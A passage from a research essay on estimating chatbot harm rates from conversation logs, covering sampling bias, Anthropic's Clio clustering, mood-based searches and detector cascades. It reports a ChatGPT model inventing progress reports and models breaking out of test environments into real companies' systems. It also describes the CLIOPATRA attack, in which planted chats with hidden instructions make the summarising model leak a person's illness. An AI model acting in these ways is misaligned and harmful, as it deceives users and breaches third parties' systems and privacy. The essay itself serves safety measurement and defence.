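Williams and colleagues compared how much the rate of each kind of misbehaviour varied between weeks under one model with how much it changed from one model to the next. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, variation between deployments was larger, so the largest differences came with a change of model. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, someone comparing one week of an old model with one week of its successor could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model.

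There are two reasons for caution about this finding. OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments while each model was in use, so some of the variation within a deployment may come from changes to the product rather than in what users asked. Some must also come from chance. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations cover about 14 weeks, and unsafe self-harm content occurred in 5.6 of every 100,000 of its replies, which would produce less than one case a week in such a sample. A rate based on so few cases will fluctuate even if nothing has changed.

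Still, there are good reasons to expect use to change over time. Williams and colleagues mention new applications, world events, new third-party tools, changes to privacy settings and the seasons. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of consumer ChatGPT traffic in June 2024 to 73% a year later, mainly because existing users changed what they used it for. If a harm occurred only in those messages, and at a constant rate, its rate across all messages would have risen by 38% without any change in the model.

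A new model can change what people write. In WildChat, Zhu and colleagues found that people settle into habits of phrasing within a few sessions, but started to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The first days after a launch may therefore not represent later use. Williams and colleagues registered a measurement window for GPT-5.4 that ran from one week to three weeks after release.

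The best time window depends on the purpose. A long window averages over seasons and unusual events, while a short, recent one is closer to what the next model will face. Williams and colleagues used long windows but later thought recent data might have been better for forecasting. If the share of traffic kept in the log varies over time, researchers also need to weight the data. Chatterji and colleagues drew their messages from a table that OpenAI had sampled at different rates over time, so they adjusted the weights to keep a fixed ratio to the total number of messages sent.

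### Harm that no single record contains

Even a log of every conversation would omit harm that happens outside the conversations. A user may act on bad advice the next morning, or lose a friend after sending a message that a chatbot wrote. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, but they found cases where harm seemed to have followed. Some users said they regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and others had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed.

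Those cases are visible only because the users came back and wrote about what happened. Someone who regrets a message and stops using the chatbot leaves the same record as someone who was happy with it. Counting such reports therefore gives a minimum number of harmed users. The undercount may be largest for the most serious outcomes, since a person in hospital is unlikely to return to the conversation.

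Other harm is spread over many accounts. With Clio, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to generate spam meant to manipulate search engines. Anthropic describes such coordinated misuse as invisible at the level of a single conversation. For example, a request for an article about garden furniture looks harmless unless the reader knows that hundreds of accounts are making nearly identical requests. A grader that reads one conversation at a time could therefore label every conversation correctly and still report no harm.

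An analyst has to compare accounts to find such a network. But an automated process removed the identifiers that linked conversations to accounts before Williams and colleagues used their data. This protects users, but researchers can't use the data to count affected people or trace a campaign. The covariance formula doesn't help with this kind of harm, because the problem lies in the value of h. Analysts need other information, such as links between accounts or later contact with users.

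### Reweighting to known totals

When logging depends on something the operator can measure, researchers can correct for it. They group use by that factor, calculate the rate of harmful behaviour in each group's logged records, and average the rates, weighting each by the group's share of all use.

Suppose that English accounts for 60% of a chatbot's conversations but 80% of its log. The logged rate of harm is 0.04% in English and 0.10% in other languages. The overall rate in the log is 0.8 × 0.04% + 0.2 × 0.10%, or 0.052%. Weighting the two rates by each group's share of all conversations gives 0.6 × 0.04% + 0.4 × 0.10%, or 0.064%. To make this correction, the operator needs only the total number of conversations in each language, which it may know even if it can't study the text of some of them.

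Reweighting by language works if, within each language, logged and unlogged conversations are equally likely to be harmful. That assumption fails across languages when people switch to private mode for their most troubling conversations. Reweighting also can't represent a group with no records. Williams and colleagues have no Temporary Chats in their data, and giving more weight to ordinary chats on similar topics would assume that the two kinds of chat are alike.

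Weights can even make an estimate worse. Meng shows that unequal weights magnify whatever correlation remains between being recorded and being harmful, by a factor of

√(1 + CV²/(1 - f))

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example, each English record has a weight of 0.75 and each of the others a weight of 2, so CV² is 0.25. If the log covers 60% of use, the factor is about 1.27. The weights must therefore remove more than a fifth of the correlation before they reduce the error.

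Pollsters can sometimes weight their data to match a known figure. One US survey panel weights its COVID-19 surveys to the official vaccination count, which makes its error on vaccination zero by design. No comparable count exists for chatbot harms.

Weights are much more reliable when the researcher chose the sampling rates. For catastrophic failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where failure is more likely, then weighting the results to correct for it. This works because the researcher knows each logged conversation's chance of selection. Weights meant to correct for private mode are less reliable because nobody knows the chance that a user will choose it.

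### Bounds on the missing part

A researcher who knows the size of the unlogged part, but nothing about its contents, can calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. If the log covers a share f of use and has a rate a, and the rate in the rest is u, then the true rate is

f × a + (1 - f) × u

With a at 0.05%, the result depends on u and on the coverage of the log:

| Harm in unlogged use | True rate, 60% logged | True rate, 95% logged |
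|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.03% | 0.048% |
| Same rate as in the log | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Five times the logged rate | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| Ten times the logged rate | 0.23% | 0.073% |
| Every use harmful | 40.03% | 5.05% |

The lowest figure is useful because at least 0.03% of all use was harmful, whatever happened in unlogged private chats. The highest figure doesn't help estimate a rare harm, because even 5% of use is far more than anyone expects to be harmful.

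To get a useful upper limit, the researcher has to assume a limit on u and defend it. One good way is to work backwards from a decision. If the operator would delay a release at a true rate of 0.1%, and 60% of use is logged, the unlogged rate would have to be 3.5 times the logged rate for the true rate to reach that threshold. People who know the product can then argue about whether 3.5 is plausible. Meng similarly suggests deciding which values of ρ are realistic by using earlier or related studies whose true answers eventually became known.

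These limits allow only for missing records. The sampling error in a and the grader's mistakes widen the range further.

### Surveys and donated histories

Data from outside the log can show whether the assumptions are reasonable. Surveys reach people whose conversations the operator excludes, and can collect information about what happened after a conversation ended, but their results are hard to compare with a rate per conversation. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) had people rate how often they use chatbots for five purposes, including personal and emotional support, on a four-point scale from "never" to "very often". "Very often" might mean three conversations a month to one person and three a day to another. The survey can therefore help to show which groups seek emotional support from chatbots, but its results can't be converted into a share of conversations.

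Chatterji and colleagues note reasons to expect bias in what people report about their own use. They found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% concerned games and role play. An outside ranking had put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI, but it drew on examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, which Chatterji and colleagues believe gave an unrepresentative picture. People are probably more likely to post about a chatbot that helped their marriage than about one that shortened an email. However, Chatterji and colleagues' own figures exclude messages from under-18s and deleted conversations, both of which could plausibly contain more personal talk than the rest.

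Researchers can also ask users for copies of their conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with the OpenAI study, analysed complete ChatGPT exports from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The exports contain 202,590 conversations and each person's stated age and gender. An independent collection of this size is valuable because outsiders can't reanalyse the summary figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who rely on chatbots for subjective personal questions, added the histories of 52 users to its analysis of public logs because curated datasets may not reflect everyday use.

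Donated histories can include people whom the operator's studies exclude, such as those who opted out of model training. But people choose whether to donate, and someone with an embarrassing history has a reason to refuse. Donated collections can also be too small to contain rare cases. If 0.15% of users show a sign of distress in a given week, a group of 52 would contain 0.08 such people on average. At a rate of 0.076% of conversations, the four-country collection would contain about 154 cases, enough for a rough check, though many could come from the same few people.

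### Stating which slice was sampled

Readers need to know which records a rate describes, whatever correction the researcher makes. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) identifies its records as a set of Australian conversations from WildChat and warns that WildChat may over-represent certain users, platforms and models. It presents its comparisons with other countries and with OpenAI's global figures as descriptive only, because the datasets may differ in their users, dates and classification methods.

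A full statement for a chatbot log might read: "0.05% of replies by this model, between 12 and 26 March, to logged-in adults on consumer plans who allowed the use of their data, excluding temporary chats and conversations with attachments." It should also give the share of all use that this slice makes up. Readers need that number to calculate any of the bounds above, and they can't get it from a list of exclusions without sizes, which could cover 5% of use or half of it.

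## Searching the logs for harms nobody has named

A grader can only label a harm that someone has already noticed and described to it. Nobody can read a million conversations to look for new harms, so researchers have used language models to sort a log into themes that a person can skim, or to pick out conversations in which something probably went wrong.

### How Clio groups conversations

Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, sorts a sample of Claude conversations into thousands of named groups. A small model, originally Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a question about it in at most two sentences. The question, which Anthropic calls a facet, might be what the user wanted. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other proper nouns, so a typical answer is that the user asked how to fix a broken dishwasher. Some facets, such as the number of turns,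 are computed without a model.

A second model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Each conversation is now a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and an algorithm called k-means divides the points into k clusters. It looks for the k centres that minimise

Σ ||x_i - c_i||²

where x_i is the embedding of conversation i and c_i is the centre closest to it. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until little changes. The analyst chooses k, which can run to many thousands. Anthropic keeps its values secret because they would help people who misuse Claude to estimate how much coordinated activity they could get away with before it formed a cluster of its own.

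A larger model then names each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and, for contrast, 50 from just outside it. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The model is instructed to use blunt names, such as "Generate blog spam for gambling websites".

Thousands of names are still too many to read, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for batches of about 40 neighbouring clusters, merges the duplicates, places each cluster under the category that fits best, and renames each category to match its contents. The number of groups shrinks by the same factor at each level, so 1,000 clusters might go into 100 categories and those into 10. An analyst can browse from the top down and colour the clusters by another facet, such as language or how often Claude refused. Anthropic estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000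 conversations.

The choice of facet limits what the analyst can find. Suppose Claude gives a dangerous answer to an ordinary question about a child's dose of paracetamol. If the facet is the user's request, the conversation is grouped with hundreds of others about children's medicines, most of them with good answers, and nothing on the map distinguishes it. To find such failures, the analyst needs a facet that describes the system's behaviour.

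### How reliable the clusters are

Anthropic's staff compared 200 summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the topics. The staff also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their assigned cluster.

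To test the whole process, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, but only 84% in a similar set covering 18 harmful topics. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the invented conversations. Both results are good, but the average topic made up at least 5% of its test set, so the tests don't show whether Clio would separate out a harm that occurs in one conversation in a thousand.

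These figures also apply only to facets about topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original tests never covered facets that require Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. When asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong with every one, however trivial. In Anthropic's made-up example of a facet about users' attitudes to running, Claude might decide that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes running. Anthropic's remedy is to allow the answer "nothing notable", or to cluster only conversations that a separate classifier has already flagged.

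Cluster names can also exaggerate. The naming prompt tells Claude to describe harmful behaviour specifically, and Claude tends to name a problem where it can, so sound legal guidance may be grouped under "uncredentialed legal advice". This is tolerable in a search, because an analyst loses only an hour on a false lead, while a bland name could hide a real harm permanently. It is a much more serious fault when counting harms, and two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories and using the clusters to see what each category contains.

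### What Anthropic found

Besides the search-engine spam network, Anthropic found a large cluster of sexually explicit role-play in which many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure. Heavy traffic from a few accounts also led Anthropic to discover that they were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it brought together requests that a search for matching text would have missed. Authorised staff read the flagged conversations before Anthropic removed any accounts. As one would expect from clustering users' requests, all of these cases are misuse by customers rather than Claude failing someone who asked for help in good faith.

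Anthropic also ran Clio at times when it thought unforeseen problems were likely. It used Clio in October 2024, after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. For the elections, Claude first picked out conversations about American politics, and staff then reviewed the clusters. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as producing campaign material, which its policies prohibit.

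Anthropic also used the clusters to check its existing safety classifiers. Claude scored each of 500,000 sampled conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and Anthropic compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and Anthropic found several classifier errors in the clusters where the two differed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

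Anthropic treated Claude's score as correct, but had checked it against human judgement on only 200 conversations, where the rank correlation was 0.84. Some of the disagreements could therefore be mistakes in Claude's score. A harm that both measures miss produces no disagreement, so the comparison can't reveal it.

Clio has since become a general research tool. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) describes its use on about a million conversations from one week to study the work people bring to Claude, and Sharma and colleagues used it in their study of 1.5 million conversations. In 2026 Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations.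 Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the text. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question from the Oxford group because it suspected that bad wording had distorted them.

### Minimum group sizes and rare patterns

To protect privacy, Clio requires a minimum number of conversations and accounts in each cluster, which can hide a rare harm even in a very large sample. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and a harm occurs in one in 35,000, the rate Williams and colleagues set as their threshold for unnamed failures. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about seven cases, and Clio would discard them. For a 95% chance of at least 50 cases, the expected number must be about 62, which requires a sample of 2.2 million. This assumes that k-means puts every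 case in the same cluster. If it spreads them evenly over three, the sample has to be roughly three times as large. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a rare harm may end up in a cluster whose name describes something else.

Anthropic drops the minimum sizes for safety runs. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that staff can link the results of these runs to individual accounts, and that only a small number of people may see them. This is a reasonable compromise, but outside researchers get the version that hides small patterns, so they can learn that a harm is common but can't check a company's claim that a rare one is absent.

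Even without the minimum, rare harms would not be easy to see. If a cluster of 2,000 conversations contains 20 harmful ones and Claude names it from 50 random summaries, there is about a 60% chance that none of those summaries comes from a harmful conversation. If one or two do, Claude still won't mention them in the name, because its instructions are to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries. Colouring the map by concern score doesn't help much either, because if the 20 score 5 and the rest score 1, the cluster's average is only 1.04. Anthropic accepts that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

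In Anthropic's original test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. In 2026 a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters that Anthropic was about to publish. They failed, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which will also hide more of the rare patterns.

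*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that exploits the minimum cluster size. The attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 copies of a chat that resembles the target's and contains hidden instructions to the summarising model. The target's own chat brings the cluster up to 50, so the tool releases a description, and the instructions make the model include the illness. The attack worked for up to 65% of the invented medical chats in the test.

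Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards and the planted chats would have to be selected in a random sample. The sampling is a serious obstacle because, if a study takes one conversation in a hundred, the target's chat has a 99% chance of being left out. Annamalai and colleagues answer that opening the tool to outside researchers gives those researchers, and people they know, the details an attacker needs. They want formal privacy guarantees instead. Raising the minimum does little against this attack except force the attacker to plant more copies.

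### Starting from users who become upset

A user's reaction can also point to a failure that no one has listed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI has tried on past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. A reasoning model looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens. It then considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, quotes the evidence, and describes the apparent effect on the user. Models then group these diagnoses to find recurring problems.

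In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows. The user ran it, then reported that all their data was gone. A grader that read only the code might have found nothing wrong. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In a third, it made an offer of further help that was harmless by itself, but it ended eight replies in a row with the same offer until the user told it to stop.

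Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't explain who or what identified the violations. If the same model judged both mood and violations, any tendency to judge some conversations too harshly on both would inflate the ratio. The doubling also doesn't prove that the violations upset people, because someone going through a divorce may become sadder whatever ChatGPT does, and ChatGPT may make more mistakes on such subjects. Whatever the cause, worsening mood is useful for a search if reading those conversations first finds violations sooner than reading at random.

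By that standard, a factor of two is useful but small. Let w be the share of conversations in which mood worsens. If violations are twice as common there as elsewhere, the share of all violating conversations that the search can reach is

2w / (1 + w)

If the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations, those conversations contain 9.5% of the violating ones, so searching only those conversations would miss the other 90.5%. The signal may help mainly because upset users often say what went wrong, which makes an unfamiliar failure easier to recognise.

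The search also depends on the model that does the judging. Sheahan tested several on a set of real and deliberately provoked conversations that human experts had labelled. Each judge rated problems from 0 to 7 for severity. GPT-5 came closest to the experts' ratings, followed by the older models o3 and o1, and the F1 scores had the same order. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number,

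F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

so a judge can't score well by flagging everything or by flagging almost nothing. The better judges gained mainly in sensitivity. Longer reasoning helped less than a more capable model. Because the test set contained more problems than real traffic does, precision in use would be lower, but the ranking still matters. A log that o1 searched without result might yield something to a newer judge.

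The judges' diagnoses matched some known differences between models. GPT-5 drew more complaints about its tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. This match is good evidence that the judges detect real differences, but it doesn't show how well they find failures nobody knew about.

### Harms that leave no trace in mood

Some harms please the user, such as when a chatbot confirms someone's delusion and they may leave the conversation delighted. Users who never come back to complain also give no signal of harm, and the owner of the spreadsheet could easily have been one of them.

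Harm to other people is also easy to miss. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user asked ChatGPT to improve a message pleading with someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation only because the message described distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. In another case, ChatGPT helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The search found the conversation because the user's mood fell while they waited anxiously for her reply, which was unrelated to the harm. User mood provides no signal when an agent works for hours without anyone writing to it.

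Users' mood can also worsen when the system does the right thing. The Oxford group in Anthropic's pilot found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed with them, and to be more positive when it was warm. A search based on mood will therefore find many justified refusals and few cases of bad advice given in a warm, agreeable way. Sheahan uses mood only as a place to start looking, and stresses that it isn't a goal for training. Training a model to keep users cheerful would remove the drops in mood that the search relies on, while the harm would remain.

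### Re-reading stored agent runs

Sometimes an incident at one company leads people to name a harm, and another company then finds examples of it in its old records. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar.

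Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Neither Anthropic nor the firm that ran the exercises had known before then that a configuration error had left the exercises connected to the internet. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems*, the earliest incident was in April, and two of the three organisations didn't know about the breaches until Anthropic contacted them.

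These runs were tests, so they can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen in ordinary use, although the systems Claude entered were real. They do show how easily a rare event can go unnoticed in stored records. One of the three incidents spanned four runs, so together they involved at least six. If the number was exactly six, someone who read 500 of the 141,006 runs at random had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. Anthropic found them because it knew what to look for and still had the records.

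### Confirming a pattern

A search might turn up a dozen conversations in which a chatbot promises to keep working after it has sent its reply. These could reflect a real pattern in the model's behaviour, or they could be coincidences that a judge, asked to find problems, has described in the same words.

The researcher begins by writing a definition that someone else could apply, for instance: "The reply states that the system will continue a task after this message, or reports progress on such work, when it has no means of doing so." The last clause matters because the same promise would be true in products that can run scheduled tasks. While writing the definition, the researcher often finds that the dozen cases are two different problems, or that half of them aren't problems.

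Readers who didn't take part in the search then apply the definition to a mixture of suspected cases and ordinary conversations, without knowing which are which. If they mark 40 of 50 suspected cases and 2 of 50 ordinary ones, the definition picks out something distinctive. If they mark 40 suspected cases and 30 ordinary ones, it describes much of what the chatbot normally does. The readers also need to be able to answer that nothing is wrong. Rerunning the model that proposed the pattern is a poor substitute for independent readers, because it will probably repeat its mistakes.

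The test should use fresh records, preferably from other users, because the conversations that suggested a pattern will always appear to support it. Suppose an analyst compares 2,000 clusters before and after a new model's release, and the release changed nothing. Each cluster is expected to contain ten conversations after the release. About seven of the 2,000 will contain 20 or more by chance, and anyone who looks only at those seven will think that some behaviour has doubled. In a fresh sample of the same size, each of the seven has only a 0.35% chance of reaching 20 again, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 2.4%.

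An analyst without fresh records can require stronger evidence instead. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of patterns examined. To keep the total risk at 5% across 2,000 clusters, the analyst tests each cluster at 0.0025%, which requires at least 26 conversations where ten were expected. An analyst testing only seven candidates on fresh records would need at least 20. Sheahan reports that the differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

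A correction works only if the analyst counts every pattern examined, including the ones that led nowhere. Each rewording of a facet and each breakdown by language adds patterns to the count. So does each new clustering of the same conversations, because Clio produces different groups every time. An analyst who reruns Clio until a striking cluster appears, but corrects only for the clusters in the final run, makes the test look much stricter than it was.

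Outside researchers who use Anthropic's tool can complete only part of this process. They can turn a cluster from one study into a defined category and count it in the next study, which draws a new random sample. But Claude does the reading in both studies, and nobody outside the company can check its answers against the conversations.

A real pattern can also fail to reappear, because even a large fresh sample can miss a rare harm by chance. When the suspected harm is serious, the researcher should work out how many cases to expect in the fresh sample before concluding from their absence that the pattern isn't real.

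## Defining a label and applying it to millions of records

A label needs a written definition that people and a grader can apply in the same way. "Chatbots that make people too attached" is too vague to count, because two readers will disagree about which conversations qualify. When a grader applies a definition to a million records, any ambiguity in it will affect labels throughout the log.

### What counts and what does not

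Akpinar and colleagues broke down a general concern about psychological harm into eight specific behaviours. They chose behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, that could be defined narrowly and that a reader could identify from a single reply. Each definition lists similar language that doesn't count as the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | "I want to keep existing" | A summary of philosophical debates about consciousness |
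| Claiming human experience | Recalling a childhood as the system's own | A story clearly framed as an illustration |
| Claiming a physical body | "I am sitting next to you" | "I searched the web", if it did |
| Claiming emotions | "I miss you" | "I'm happy to help" |
| Reinforcing attachment | Asking the user to stay because the system would be lonely | An ordinary offer to continue later |
| Encouraging users to replace people | Claiming to be better company than friends | Saying that a chatbot can complement other support |
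| Promising unconditional agreement | "I will always back you up" | Support for one particular decision |
| Encouraging privacy violations | Instructions for secretly tracking someone | Advice about the user's own accounts |

The last column matters most in a large log. If 5% of replies contain "I'm happy to help" and the grader counts that phrase as a claim of emotion, the rare replies that say "I miss you" will be hard to find among the false flags.

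Definitions usually need several drafts. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They started with 53 labels. In three rounds, they compared their own judgements with a grader's and rewrote definitions where the two differed, ending with 28 labels. Each label has up to 12 examples that fit or don't fit, with reasons.

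This kind of tuning makes agreement higher on the records used for tuning than on new ones. Akpinar and colleagues therefore set aside 30% of their human-labelled replies for a final test and used the rest to choose thresholds.

### Severity levels

A yes-or-no label treats a passing remark and an emergency alike. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which describes a tool that warns people about risks while they chat, uses two levels and reserves "high" for an immediate and material threat to someone's safety, security or wellbeing. Sharma and colleagues use four levels, from none to severe. Akpinar and colleagues use none, but a scale for their privacy label might look like this:

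| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| None | The reply explains how to check one's own phone for spyware |
| Low | The reply says the user is right to read a partner's messages, but gives no method |
| High | The reply gives working steps for hiding a tracker on a partner's phone |

The two upper levels differ in whether the reply supplies a method, which a reader can point to in the text. With labels like "somewhat concerning" and "very concerning", each reader would have to decide where one level ends and the next begins.

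A grader's confidence that a message matches a label does not measure how severe the behaviour is. Moore and colleagues had their grader score from 0 to 10 how well each message matched a definition, so a minor but clear case could score ten. For most labels they counted scores of seven or more as a match, but they required at least nine for the labels about self-harm and violence, to reduce false flags.

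### Conduct, signs of harm and harm itself

A label can describe what the system did, what the user's messages suggest about their state, or what happened to the user. If the system tells a user "I miss you", that is conduct by the system. If the user writes that they have stopped seeing friends, that is a sign of harm. The harm itself is the loss of those friendships, which reviewers can rarely confirm from the log.

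Akpinar and colleagues label only the AI's conduct, while OpenAI estimates how many users are in distress each week from signs in their messages. Moore and colleagues label the AI's conduct and the user's distress separately, so they could examine how chatbots responded to distressed users. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

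Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted action in 0.018%. They found no case in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements, but they had no real example to test that label on, so this is weak evidence that there were no such cases.

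Combining conduct and signs in one label makes models harder to compare. If "harmful attachment" requires both an affectionate reply and a distressed user, the rate will fall when fewer distressed people use the product, even if the model is just as affectionate as before.

### One reply or the whole conversation

Akpinar and colleagues' grader takes its evidence from one reply and uses earlier turns only to decide whether an exception applies. Moore and colleagues' grader is given each message with the three before it. Either grader can miss important context. For example, "I think you should go through with it" might refer to a haircut or to a suicide plan that the user described 20 turns earlier. OpenAI also notes that signs of risk can be subtle or spread across messages.

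A grader that reads the whole conversation can connect those turns, but even a full transcript may omit information the system had. *Safety Nudges* reminds its grader that a chatbot may have used web searches or stored memories that the transcript doesn't show. Without the reminder, a grader might label a correct fact from a search as made up.

Labelling whole conversations also makes long ones more likely to be labelled positive, because they contain more replies. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of containing a behaviour, a conversation with five replies has a 5% chance of containing it and one with 50 has a 39% chance. A product with longer conversations will therefore have a higher rate per conversation, even if its replies are no worse.

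### Comparing three detectors

To build training data, Akpinar and colleagues had a grader label each of their test replies three times for each behaviour and kept the majority answer. The grader was GPT-5.4.2, except for privacy violations, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro2 labelled because GPT-5.4.2 didn't reliably return judgements. All three answers agreed for 86.8% of the labels, so the grader was consistent, but it could still have made the same mistake each time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated votes add little when a grader's errors are correlated.

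The cheapest detector converts each reply into an embedding of 3,072 numbers and calculates, separately for each behaviour, the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^-(w·x + b))

where x is the embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b to match the grader's labels. The detector flags the reply when p passes a threshold. A small neural network, which Akpinar and colleagues also tried, ranked replies no better than this simpler formula.

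Direct grading is slower and more expensive because the language model checks every reply for every behaviour three times. The cascade first screens replies with the embedding classifier, using the highest threshold that still catches at least 90% of positive cases in the development data. It sends only the candidates above that threshold to the grader and flags a behaviour only if the grader also detects it.

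| Records and measure | Embedding classifier | Direct grading | Cascade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Held-out test, precision | 76.3% | 80.1% | 86.0% |
| Held-out test, sensitivity | 74.2% | 77.9% | 76.1% |
| DelusionEval public examples, precision | 65.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| AICompanionBench, precision | 38.1% | Not reported | 76.3% |
| DelusionEval larger release, replies flagged | 37.8% | 21.5% | 14.9% |
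| WildChat, replies flagged | 3.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Each held-out figure is an unweighted average across the eight behaviours. The held-out test contains only about 190 replies, so small differences between detectors may be due to chance. All the detectors were weak on claims of emotion, with F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.58.

DelusionEval comes from the same users that Moore and colleagues studied. Its public part contains 177 distinct replies, many chosen to illustrate delusion-related behaviour, so precision should be higher there than in ordinary traffic, where true cases are rarer. AICompanionBench consists of excerpts from the companion chatbot Replika that Reddit users posted, and its precision estimates are based on 100 flagged cases covering six of the behaviours.

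The last two rows show how often each detector flagged something, not how often it was right. The two right-hand WildChat figures can't both be correct as printed. The cascade flags only replies that the grader also flags, so it can't flag nearly four times as many as direct grading. Akpinar and colleagues may have swapped the two numbers.

On 10,066 WildChat replies, the cascade reportedly needed 97.1% fewer grader calls than direct grading. Checking each reply for eight behaviours takes about 80,500 judgements, and the screen left about 2,300 of them for the grader. On the held-out test, which contained far more positive cases, the reduction was 73%. A cascade avoids the most grader calls when harm is rare, which is also when it is most needed. But nobody has measured how many positive WildChat cases the screen discarded, because Akpinar and colleagues didn't have people label a representative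 sample of the replies.

Companion chatbots exposed a gap in the training data, from which Akpinar and colleagues had excluded requests for role-play. On AICompanionBench, direct grading found claims of a physical body in 26.7% of replies. Actions between asterisks, a common way to write role-play, appeared in 77.1% of the flagged replies and 25.1% of the unflagged ones. The classifier may therefore have missed real claims of embodiment, or the grader may have taken fiction literally. A better model can't resolve this until someone decides whether the label includes role-played actions such as "*takes your hand*".

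### What a cascade loses

Suppose a screen keeps 90% of harmful records and the grader catches 90% of the harmful records it receives. Together they find 81% of harmful records (0.9 × 0.9) and miss nearly one in five. The same calculation applies to two-stage medical testing. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on tests for neglected tropical diseases, describes the usual order as a highly sensitive test followed by a highly specific one. This order makes sense because patients whom the first test rules out don't get the second.

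The 81% is exact if researchers measured the grader's 90% on records that the screen had kept. If they measured it on harmful records in general, the result depends on whether the two stages miss the same ones. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the formula

S = S₁ × S₂ + C

where S₁ and S₂ are the sensitivities of the two tests and C is the covariance between their results among the animals that have the disease. With two sensitivities of 90%, C can range from -0.01 to 0.09. The cascade finds 80% if the two stages miss entirely different records and 90% if they miss exactly the same ones.

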